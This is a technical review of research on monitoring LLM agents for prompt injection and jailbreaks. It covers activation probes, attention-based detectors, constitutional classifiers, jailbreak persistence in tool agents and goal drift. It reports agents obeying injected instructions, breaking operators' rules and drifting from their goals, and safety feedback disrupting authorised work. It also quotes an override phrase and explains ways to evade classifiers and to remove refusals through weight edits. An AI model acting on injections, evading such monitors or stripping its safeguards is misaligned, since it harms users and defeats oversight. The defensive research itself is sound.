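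If a monitor raises an alarm at step 5 of a recorded run, the recording does not show whether the agent would have stopped, asked the user, or tried another route. MELON cannot be scored from a log alone because it needs a live agent for its second run. The attacks in a recording are also fixed, so they do not show how an attacker would adapt to the detector. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on injection attacks used automated search to find effective wording, while the benchmarks they reviewed used handwritten templates. In another study, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite, researchers cut attack success to zero on four public benchmarks with a simple filter that cleaned tool outputs, and concluded that the benchmarks needed to be harder.

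These recordings also don't show how often a detector would raise false alarms in everyday use at a company. AgentDrift's runs have at most 11 steps, and one model generated all of them. A better test would use logs from real agents whose users sometimes tell them to follow instructions in a document. It would include long stretches of ordinary work and attacks written by people who had studied the detector.

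## Experiments that read a model's internal state during an injection

A text filter checks a tool output before the agent's model processes it, and an action monitor checks the step the agent then proposes. In between, the model turns the tool output into activations, which anyone running the model can read before it writes a reply. Several research groups have searched these activations for signs of an injection. Early detectors scored almost perfectly on their designers' own tests, but later studies found large weaknesses when tool outputs were long or when the tests included matched controls.

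### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. Researchers often examine the list for the last token before the agent's reply, because the model computes it from the whole prompt and uses it to start the reply.

A linear probe reduces that list to a single score:

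$$z = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** is an equally long list of weights, and *b* is a constant. The second formula converts the score to a number *p* between 0 and 1, which researchers treat as the probability of an attack. To train the probe, they run the model on labelled examples, save the activations, and adjust **w** and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for attacks and close to 0 for harmless cases. This doesn't change the model. Researchers usually fit a separate probe at each layer and keep the best one.

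The agent's model already computes the activations, so a probe adds almost no computation. But a successful probe shows only that the activations differ between two groups of examples, not why they differ or whether the difference affects the model's choice of action.

### What the detectors measure

TaskTracker, an early detector described in *Get my drift?* (2024), records a model's activations after it has processed only the user's task and again after it has also processed the external text. TaskTracker subtracts one set of activations from the other, and a classifier learns which changes accompany a planted task. For example, if the user wants a summary of new mail, a message containing an instruction to forward invoices should change the activations differently from an ordinary message.

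*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measured attention instead. When a model processes a token, its attention heads assign weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes. The researchers found that injections shift some heads' attention from the user's instruction to the planted one. To find these heads, they compared 30 harmless sentences with the same sentences followed by "Ignore previous instruction and say" and a random word. In Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, only about 0.3% of heads separated the two sets clearly enough to keep.

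The detector averages over the chosen heads *H*. In the version that the designers released as code, the focus score is

$$FS = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\frac{A_h(I)}{A_h(I)+A_h(D)}$$

where *A<sub>h</sub>*(*I*) is the attention that head *h* gives to the user's instruction and *A<sub>h</sub>*(*D*) is the attention it gives to the external data. A low score suggests an attack. On two collections of short prompts, the AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for all five models tested.

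Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, observed that injections put instructions where there should be only data. They trained a linear classifier on 10,000 clean passages and 10,000 with an inserted instruction, using the last token's activations at the layer where the classifier was most accurate. On average, it flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of injected ones. But PIShield processes the external text without the user's request, so it can't distinguish injected instructions from ones the user asked the agent to follow.

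Role probes test for the confusion that Ye and colleagues exploited with their fake passages of reasoning. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) describes how these probes are trained. Researchers present the same document as a system message, a user message, an assistant message and a tool output, so that the classifier can't rely on the topic, and train it to predict the role from the model's activations. They then apply it to text planted in a tool output to measure how strongly the model represents that text as the user's. In 1,000 sampled trials from Ye and colleagues' study, attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest "user" scores and 70% in the group with the highest.

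For agents with a narrow job, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, built a detector that needs no attack examples. They write about 30 pairs of requests, one against the operator's rules and one within them. For a recipe assistant, a pair might be a question about recycling and a question about baking a cake. At each layer, they average the difference in activations to get a direction **v**, and then measure how far a new request lies along it:

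$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}_i^{+}-\mathbf{h}_i^{-}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The plus sign marks the forbidden request in each pair, and the minus sign the permitted one. The detector combines the scores from several layers and raises an alarm when the combined score exceeds a threshold. It missed fewer than 1% of attacks. In the main examples, users try to talk the assistant into an unrelated task, which this report calls a jailbreak. An injection that tells an email assistant to forward an email may be harder to catch this way, because forwarding email is part of the assistant's job.

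### Long tool outputs

Attention Tracker and TaskTracker both raised many false alarms on long texts. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, Attention Tracker flagged none of the clean texts in four collections of short prompts, but 99% and 98% of those in two collections of long documents. TaskTracker flagged 86% and 71% of the same clean long documents. One likely reason for Attention Tracker's failure is that a long document takes up more of the model's attention even when it is harmless. Hung and colleagues had found that length had a negligible effect, but they tested much shorter texts.

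Because agents often read long tool outputs, *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested Attention Tracker on banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo. Attention Tracker's AUROC averaged 0.57 over five models, not much better than guessing, compared with 0.97 on short prompts.

Kawasaki and Lee examined one small model, Qwen2 1.5B, to find out why. Under attack, about 42% of its attention heads gave a larger share of their attention to the user's instruction, the opposite of what Attention Tracker assumes. Attention Tracker discards such heads when it selects which ones to monitor. Kawasaki and Lee's own version, AttnDA, gives each head a positive or negative weight. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 when trained on AgentDojo cases, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on other data. These figures are rough because there were only 51 AgentDojo cases,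 and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.94 is 0.84 to 1.00.

### Exposure probes on multi-turn agents

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on agents. They collected AgentDojo runs from eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 61,000 runs for most models. At each turn, just before the agent replied, they saved the activations and recorded whether the latest tool output contained an injection. This label doesn't depend on whether the agent obeyed the injection, so they call the resulting probe an exposure probe.

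The researchers trained each probe on eight combinations of application, attack wording and system message, and tested it on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures may be slightly high because the researchers used scores from the same test to choose which layer to report. A probe for one of the smaller models, Qwen3-8B, also reached 0.965 on runs from two other benchmarks without retraining.

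The same data gave weaker results for other labels. With Qwen3-8B, a probe for an injection in the latest tool output scored between 0.959 and 0.976 across the tests. A probe for an injection anywhere earlier in the run scored between 0.874 and 0.932, and one for whether the attack would succeed scored between 0.825 and 0.891. The activations at a single moment therefore gave more information about what the agent had just read than about what it would eventually do.

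Dong and colleagues considered whether a probe might learn an accidental feature of its training examples. They found that the gap between training and test scores shrank with more training data, and took this as a sign that the probe relied less on such features. But an accidental feature that separates attacks from harmless cases in both the training and test data would not produce a gap.

### Conversations without the injection

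Dong and colleagues took their harmless examples from other moments in attacked runs, either before the injection arrived or after the agent moved on to another tool output. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that this makes the test too easy. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable points and usually make the tool output longer. A probe can therefore do well by detecting how far the run has progressed and how much text the agent has just read.

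To test how much position and length reveal, a classifier was trained on just seven numbers, without access to the model's activations or the text. Four describe position: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output, and all tool outputs combined. On the standard test, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. Probes trained by Dong and colleagues' method scored 0.97 to 1.00 on the same test. Because the classifier scored nearly as well, the test gives little evidence that the probes detect the injection itself.

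Kale and Vishwanath then built matched controls for six open-weight models, from about 23,000 runs per model. For each attack they prepared four other versions of the same moment:

- a **clean twin**, from a run of the same task without the injection
- a **look-alike**, with the attack's formatting around a harmless notice, for example that a planning review has moved to Friday
- a **harmless instruction** to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop
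- a **plain-text attack**, with the attacker's request but none of the formatting

A good detector should flag only the real attack and the plain-text attack. The table compares the standard probes with new ones whose training data included clean runs, look-alikes and plain-text attacks. "Familiar" means new tasks in applications from the probe's training data. The figures are medians over the six models, and the shares use the default threshold of 0.5.

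| | Familiar: standard probe | Familiar: matched training | New: standard probe | New: matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks flagged | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Attacks that fooled the agent, flagged | 100% | 99% | 100% | 88% |
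| AUROC, attack against clean twin | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The standard probes detected part of the injection, since an AUROC of 0.87 against clean twins is well above guessing. But at the default threshold they flagged four in five conversations that contained no injection. If 1% of tool outputs carried an attack and an operator sent every alarm to a slower second detector, a standard probe in a familiar application would trigger about 315,000 checks per million tool outputs. At most 10,000 of those alarms, or about 3%, could be real attacks. Matched training reduced the number of checks to 74,000.

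The two main kinds of control corrected different errors, so the classifier Kale and Vishwanath trained needed both. When they added only clean twins to its standard training data, false alarms on twins fell from 57% to 22%, but the classifier still flagged 89% of look-alikes. When they added only look-alikes, it flagged 12% of look-alikes but still flagged 37% of twins.

Some of the improvement depends on the threshold and the type of classifier. At a stricter threshold, which flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the matched probe caught 95% of successful attacks in familiar applications, compared with 79% for the standard probe. Most of this gain came from fitting the classifier differently, which raised the standard probe's 79% to 91% without any new data. Matched data mainly reduced false alarms. At the same threshold, the matched probe flagged 2% of look-alikes,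 while the standard probe flagged 22%.

#### New applications

Matched training also kept false alarms low in new applications, but the probe missed more attacks there, flagging only 58% of plain-text attacks. Results varied widely between models. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, the probe caught 96% of attacks on Qwen3-8B but 31% on Qwen3.5-9B.

Whether the matched probe catches more attacks than the standard probe also depends on how the operator sets the threshold. With the threshold carried over from the training applications, the matched probe caught 82% of successful attacks and the standard probe 80%. When the researchers instead set the threshold on normal traffic from the new application, the standard probe caught more, 87% against 74%. This stricter threshold is above most clean twins' scores, so the standard probe's main weakness matters less. Many of the matched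 probe's misses were also attacks that the agent ignored, at least for four of the six models.

#### A text filter with the same training

A simple filter that counted words and word pairs in the latest tool output also did well on the same matched data. In familiar applications, it flagged 8% of clean twins and 4% of look-alikes, fewer than the probe, and separated attacks from their twins with an AUROC of 0.99. The probe caught more plain-text attacks, 96% against the filter's 85%. The probe's threshold also worked better in new applications, where the probe caught 82% of successful attacks and the filter caught 38%. After the researchers reset the threshold using the new application's own traffic, the filter caught 87% and the probe 74%.

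Both detectors may have benefited from repeated details in AgentDojo. Every banking attack uses the same attacker account, and attacks in the office and travel applications share an email address. A detector could learn to recognise these strings in familiar applications, and Kale and Vishwanath did not test with new ones. Their training look-alikes also use only one attack format. When they put harmless notices into two other formats, the matched probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 92% for the same kind of classifier with standard training. That is still far too many for everyday use.

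### Presence, recognition and obedience

The benchmarks of recorded runs distinguished injections that an agent only reads from those it also obeys. A detector that reads activations may also respond to recognition, where the model's activations or written reasoning mark the text as suspicious. A model can recognise an injection and still obey it.

Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the exposure probe had flagged it. Another language model classified the agent's written reasoning and next action. In 47% of the turns, the reasoning recognised the risk but the agent still took a non-defensive action. In 22%, the reasoning recognised the risk and the agent acted safely, and in 31% the reasoning didn't mention the risk. An agent can also ignore an injection without comment. More than half of the turns from runs where the attack eventually failed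 contained no explicit defence. The turns came from two of the hardest attack settings and one fairly vulnerable model, so 47% is not a general rate.

In a follow-up experiment, whenever the probe raised an alarm, the researchers' software started the model's reasoning with a short passage stating that it had just seen untrusted content and must not carry out tasks from it. On difficult AgentDojo attacks, the success rate against Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. The share of ordinary tasks the model completed rose slightly, from 65.6% to 69.1%. A related model, Qwen3.5-9B, completed fewer ordinary tasks with the intervention, down from 93.8% to 88.2%. False alarms do less harm in this design than in one that stops the agent, because the agent can continue its work after a warning.

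The warning did not always help. In one run, the user wanted a recommendation for a French restaurant in Paris. After the inserted warning, the agent correctly identified the restaurant in its reasoning and wrote that it would give the user the details, but it then sent the attacker's email.

#### Comparing successful and failed attacks

Gupta and Tembey tested whether some internal signals respond more strongly to successful attacks and others to failed ones. They ran 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls on each of two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. Every prompt had a labelled task followed by labelled external content. Language models judged that 800 of Qwen's responses and 569 of Gemma's materially followed the planted instruction.

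They adapted five methods to this format: Attention Tracker, PIShield, the exposure probe, a role probe that measured how much the planted text resembled a system message, and J-lens. J-lens is a technique from Anthropic that translates activations into words the model may be about to use. They used it as a detector by looking for words such as "injection", "fake" and "fraud". The table gives each method's AUROC for successful and failed attacks, measured against the same harmless controls.

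| Detector | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was best at separating successful attacks from harmless prompts on both models, while PIShield was best at separating failed attacks from them. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection produces a strong signal that something is wrong, which also helps the model reject it. A subtler injection may produce a weaker signal but influence the reply more. Attention Tracker measures how much the model draws on the external text as it begins to respond, so its score may more closely reflect whether the model obeys the injection.

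This explanation doesn't account for the exposure probe. Like PIShield, it is a linear classifier that reads the end of the prompt, and its training labels also mark only whether an injection is present. Yet it separated successful attacks better than it did failed ones. The difference could come from the training data, since the exposure probe was trained on AgentDojo runs and PIShield on clean and injected prompts.

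Successful and failed attacks also differ in wording, and the researchers did not match them for it. On Gemma, 234 of the 569 successful attacks came from a procedure that added text presenting the planted instruction as authoritative, so a detector could respond to that text instead of to the model's obedience. But the pattern was the same on Qwen, where only 53 of the 800 successful attacks came from that procedure. The prompts also contained no sequence of tool calls, so Attention Tracker's good result does not contradict its near-chance score on agent runs.

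Gupta and Tembey also cite BASIS, a 2026 study that compared successful attacks with failed ones. Its injection detector had a perfect AUROC at detecting injections, but only 0.707 at predicting which ones would succeed. A probe trained on success labels reached 0.953 at predicting success. This is better evidence that detecting an injection and predicting whether the model will obey it need separate detectors, because the comparison between successful and failed attacks includes no harmless prompts.

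### Access and untested attacks

All these methods need a model's internal computations, which a company renting a closed model can't read. Attention Tracker also needs the full attention weights, which the fastest ways of running a model don't keep. Kawasaki and Lee found that keeping them for a 2,048-token prompt raised peak memory use from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, compared with 2.2 gigabytes for a classifier that reads activations.

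The renting company could instead feed the same text to a small open-weight model and read that model's activations. Zou and colleagues propose this for PIShield. Dong and colleagues found that their Qwen3-8B probe detected injections in other models' runs about as well as those models' own probes did. But a second model's activations can indicate only what the text contains, not how the agent's own model is representing it or whether the agent is about to follow the injected instructions.

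It is also unclear how well the probes would resist an attacker who knows about them. Dong and colleagues used a language model to rewrite injections until they fooled the agent, and the probes still had AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992 on the two models tested. However, the rewriting was aimed at defeating the agent, not the probes. Zou and colleagues report that PIShield remained effective against attackers who had full access to the model and the classifier. Kale and Vishwanath, by contrast, cite research in which attackers optimised inputs to make the activations look harmless, but they did not test their own probes against such attacks.

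The test's harmless instructions were also addressed to human readers, so it doesn't cover instructions that a user has told the agent to follow. This could particularly affect Attention Tracker, which may flag an agent's proper attention to such instructions as an attack.

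## Experiments on agents whose behaviour shifts after a jailbreak

An injected instruction comes from someone with no right to instruct the agent, so its origin is evidence of an attack. A jailbreak comes from the user, whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow. If an employee persuades an email assistant to ignore a rule, for example, every message has a legitimate sender, so the evidence of the jailbreak is a change in what the agent is willing to do.

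One way to measure the change is to make the same request after two different conversations and compare how often the agent takes the forbidden action:

$$\Delta = P(\text{forbidden action} \mid \text{jailbreak, then request}) - P(\text{forbidden action} \mid \text{harmless talk, then request})$$

Few experiments report an agent's behaviour both with and without the jailbreak, which is needed to tell whether the jailbreak changed it. Most detectors look for signs of a jailbreak within a single conversation, either in the text or in the model's activations as it writes an answer. Researchers have tested these detectors mainly on chat models, and there is much less evidence on agents.

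### Classifiers that read prompt and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described two classifiers that Anthropic built to block jailbreaks. They were trained on artificial examples created with the guidance of a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier read the user's prompt, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it, without seeing the prompt. Testers spent thousands of hours trying to break the system. The system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

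Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in this design. The first classifier could miss a harmful request if the user scattered it through harmless material. The second could miss a harmful answer if the user got the model to write in coded language that made no sense without the prompt. Such disguises also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another.

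Anthropic's researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then checks each new stretch of the answer together with the prompt. This took 50% more compute than the pair, so they put a linear probe in front of it. The probe reads the model's own activations at every layer and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier. For that traffic, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

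Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful answer may begin with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat that paragraph as suspicious. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weighted the training error at each position *t* by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

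where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and *τ* controls how sharply the weights concentrate. In a harmful exchange, nearly all the weight falls where the probe is most confident of harm, so it can score the opening as harmless without penalty. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm dominates the error, which suits a system where a single alarm cuts off the answer.

The table compares four versions. Testers had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "serious jailbreak" got the model to answer more than five of them at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

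| System | Computing cost, relative to the first design | Red-team attempts | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

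Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The system clearly uses less compute, but its gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks, so finding only one could be luck. The versions also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments to testers for later rounds. Experts working outside the payment scheme did break the third version on all the questions, using automated tools and substantial effort.

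The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those refusals may have been correct refusals of real attacks, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%, or 500 false alarms per million exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues compare the refusal rate with the original system's 0.38%. But their own version of the original design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement probably came from something other than reading the prompt and answer together.

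These classifiers check whether an answer contains knowledge that is dangerous no matter who asks for it, but an agent's rules often depend on its employer. An invoice is not harmful in itself, so a classifier for weapons information would allow the email assistant to send one to an outside address. To catch that action, a classifier would need the company's rules as well as the exchange.

### Activations while the model writes

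A jailbreak prompt may disguise its purpose, but the model has to infer what the user wants in order to answer. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to detect jailbreaks by tracking the model's activations token by token as it writes. The paper found that at the end of the prompt, the activations for jailbreaks were often mixed in with those for harmless prompts. They moved towards those for openly harmful requests as the model wrote its answer. This shift happened almost at once in Vicuna-7B, but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B.

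TrajGuard needs no jailbreak examples to define its reference regions. Liu and colleagues ran each model on 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions, and recorded the centre and spread of each group's activations at eight layers. For each token *t* that the model writes, the detector computes at each layer *l*

$$r_{l,t} = d^{\,\text{harmless}}_{l,t} - d^{\,\text{harmful}}_{l,t}$$

Each *d* is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the activations are from a group's centre while allowing for the group's spread in each direction. A high *r* means the activations are closer to the harmful group. The detector smooths these values over eight tokens, averages them over the layers to get $\bar r_t$, and updates a running score:

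$$p_t = 0.2\,\bar r_t + 0.8\,p_{t-1}$$

If the score stays at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses the answer. The threshold is the 99.5th percentile of scores on harmless conversations. The same model, given separate instructions, then reads the prompt and the unfinished answer and decides whether to stop. If it judges the answer safe, the system resets the score and the answer continues.

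The researchers tested 12 types of jailbreak on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without a defence, the jailbreaks succeeded on average 52% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. With TrajGuard, they succeeded 2% to 10% of the time. The headline 95% defence rate also counts attacks that the models refused unaided, so it is not recall. With Qwen3Guard, a language model that filters prompts, the jailbreaks succeeded 7% to 9% of the time. Qwen3Guard did slightly better than TrajGuard on one of the four models, but it slowed generation by about 43 milliseconds per token, compared with 5 for TrajGuard.

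The second check is needed to keep false positives low. On harmless test questions, many of them chosen because they sound dangerous, the full system raised the false-positive rate by 1.0 percentage point, compared with 18.4 points without the second check. Although 99.5% of harmless scores fall below the threshold, there were still many false alarms, partly because the score has many chances to cross it in a long answer.

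Prompts may contain more evidence of a jailbreak than TrajGuard's starting point suggests. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracks how a prompt's activations change from layer to layer before the model writes anything. In early layers, jailbreak prompts tended to lie near openly harmful requests, but in later layers they lay among harmless ones. A detector trained only on the paths of harmless prompts caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B. It also flagged 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. If one prompt in a hundred were a jailbreak and the rest were ordinary, about one in six flagged prompts would be a jailbreak.

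Both experiments tested only chat, and TrajGuard's used answers of about 128 tokens. TrajGuard typically needed 18 to 33 tokens to stop an attack. An agent can write a tool call in about that many, so its software would have to hold the call until the check had finished. The reference examples may also be unsuitable for agents, because an instruction to send invoices probably produces activations much like those of any other office request, even after a jailbreak.

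### Later actions in tool agents

*Jailbreak Context Lingers* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest test of tool agents, with 192 office tasks in 42 fields, such as payroll, shipping and banking. In one task, the agent is a records clerk compiling a report on an aircraft's defects. The clerk may mark a defect as "deferred" only after a signed page arrives, but the user asks the agent to mark a cargo-door defect that way immediately. In a matched harmless version, the user asks for a log entry saying the defect is still open. Both versions include the same legitimate report, which the agent can complete without breaking the rule.

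The researchers scripted the first steps of each task and paused it at two points, after the agent had read the rules and records and after it had drafted its report. At each point they prepared two copies of the conversation, one with a jailbreak attached to the user's request and one with neutral text of similar length in its place. They continued each copy twice, once starting with a reminder to review the remaining work and once starting with safety feedback. The feedback told the agent to check for harm and breaches of permission, stop anything unsafe and continue the legitimate work.

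This gives 192 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,536 pairs of continuations per agent. Across eight open-weight models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, 12,148 pairs remained after 140 with faulty labels were removed. Software checked which actions the agents had carried out, so an agent could not pass by claiming to have obeyed the rule.

Wang, Jian and colleagues report three outcomes:

- **rescue**: the agent completes the legitimate work without the forbidden action after safety feedback, but not after the neutral reminder
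- **persistent unsafe**: the agent takes the forbidden action both times
- **collateral loss**: in the harmless version, the agent completes the work after the neutral reminder but not after safety feedback

Across models, the rescue rate ranged from 0.5% to 19.3%, persistent unsafe behaviour from 1.0% to 85.7%, and collateral loss from 0% to 13.1%. Model size did not explain the differences.

#### What the feedback changed

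These categories leave out agents that took the forbidden action only after safety feedback. The table includes them, using the study's full counts for the tasks with a forbidden request. The last two columns give the persistent unsafe rate with and without the jailbreak text.

| Agent | Forbidden action after neutral reminder | Forbidden action after safety feedback | Both times, jailbreak kept | Both times, jailbreak replaced |
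|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 88% | 92% | 82% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 34% | 23% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 9% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33% | 18% | 17% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 27% | 17% | 14% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 19% | 18% | 13% | 2% |

Safety feedback clearly reduced forbidden actions in five of the eight agents. It made almost no difference in Mistral-Small-24B, and forbidden actions became slightly more common in Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. The warnings that Dong and colleagues inserted after injections worked much better, but they told the model that it had just read untrusted content. In this experiment, the forbidden request came from the user, and the feedback did not identify that request.

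The last two columns correspond to the two terms of Δ, and they give little support to the study's title. Only Gemma-3-12B and Mistral-Small-24B were clearly more likely to persist when the jailbreak text was present. Most of the others persisted as often or more often without it. Qwen3-14B broke the written rule in most tasks simply because the user asked. A detector could correctly flag those actions, but an investigator would usually be wrong to blame them on the jailbreak.

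The jailbreak text had a clearer effect on harmless work. In the four Qwen agents, safety feedback disrupted 81 authorised tasks when the text was present and 9 when it was not. The agents may have become too cautious when a safety reminder followed a suspicious prompt. In Gemma-3-12B, however, the feedback disrupted more tasks without the jailbreak text.

Rescue and collateral loss also include changes that have little to do with safety. In 195 of the 488 rescues, the agent had also avoided the forbidden action after the neutral reminder but had failed to complete its legitimate work. In Mistral-Small-24B, which had the highest rate of collateral loss, the feedback stopped the agent from completing 98 harmless tasks but led it to complete 99 others that it had left incomplete after the neutral reminder. Small changes in wording can make an agent succeed or fail, so these rates need to be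 compared with the rates of change between two equally neutral reminders.

#### Predicting the outcome

The researchers also tried to predict from activations how an agent would respond. They copied the last token's activations from the conversation with safety feedback into the one with the neutral reminder, one layer at a time. They then measured how much this changed the model's scores for the next token:

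$$e = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{z}_{\text{neutral}},\ \mathbf{z}_{\text{patched}})$$

Here **z** is the list of scores for every possible next token. The effect was small in most layers and largest in roughly the last 5%. Some of this is expected, because changes near the output pass through few remaining layers. But copying these activations also often changed the agent's next tool call to the one it had made after safety feedback. In most comparisons, it did so more often than a random change of the same size.

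A simple classifier used this effect to predict outcomes on tasks it had not seen. For persistent unsafe behaviour, it used the difference between the effect with the jailbreak text and the effect without it. The best AUROCs among the agents tested were modest: 0.675 for rescue, 0.702 for persistent unsafe behaviour and 0.777 for collateral loss, each on a different agent. The best rescue score had a 95% confidence interval of 0.545 to 0.781. Of the other agents, two scored below 0.5 on rescue and five scored between 0.53 and 0.62.

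The classifier predicts whether a warning will work, which could help an operator choose between warning an agent and stopping it. It doesn't detect whether a jailbreak has changed the agent. The experiment also tests only a short form of persistence, because the jailbreak and the forbidden request arrive in the same message and the agent has not yet obeyed either. The chat experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closer to policy drift as defined here because it uses unrelated follow-up questions. None of these agent experiments tests how an agent behaves on a different task after it has obeyed a jailbreak.

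### Goal drift under pressure

Longer agent runs come from research on goal drift, where an agent moves away from the objective in its system message. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. The system message might tell the agent to maximise profit, while messages from invented stakeholders urge it to cut emissions. The two goals require different shares, so the researchers can score drift at each step from the agent's holdings:

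$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

*B*<sub>goal</sub> is the money in shares that fit the assigned goal, *B*<sub>other</sub> is the money in shares that fit the rival goal, and *B*<sub>total</sub> is the whole budget. The score is 0 when the whole budget is in shares that fit the assigned goal and 1 when it is all in shares that fit the rival goal.

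All the agents in the 2025 study drifted under pressure. In the 2026 study, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. An agent can therefore pick up drift from an earlier agent's record, even if it resists the original pressure.

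Part of this inherited drift comes from how drift is measured. An agent that takes over a badly invested fund starts with a high drift score, and the score stays high unless the agent sells the old shares. In a related test, several models put all new money into the right shares but kept the old ones. The system message told them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings, so they failed to follow instructions, but this is different from adopting the wrong goal. Without that requirement, GPT-5-mini also had trouble following the goal.

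The results also depended on the setting. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation, in which an agent decides the order of patients in a hospital queue, and measured drift as the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. In this simulation, most of the newer models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini.

None of these experiments uses a jailbreak, and some involve no attacker. In one condition of the 2025 study, the system message told the agent to pursue a temporary goal first and then return to its main one. Agents drifted more as the temporary phase grew longer, without any outside pressure. The stakeholder messages push against the assigned goal, but they resemble disagreements an agent could meet in ordinary business. These runs would be useful as harmless cases for testing a drift detector.

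### Jailbreaks that change the weights

Jailbreaks that remove a model's refusals by changing its weights are a borderline case, because the changed behaviour is present from the first message of every conversation. Comparing two conversations with the same altered model may therefore give a Δ near zero, so it is more useful to compare the altered model with the original.

One method relies on a pattern called the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. Researchers average a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length one:

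$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}, \qquad W' = (I - \mathbf{r}\mathbf{r}^{\top})\,W$$

The second formula edits a weight matrix *W* so that it can no longer add anything to the activations along **r**, which makes the model refuse far less often. Later work suggests that refusal involves several directions, so **r** captures only part of it.

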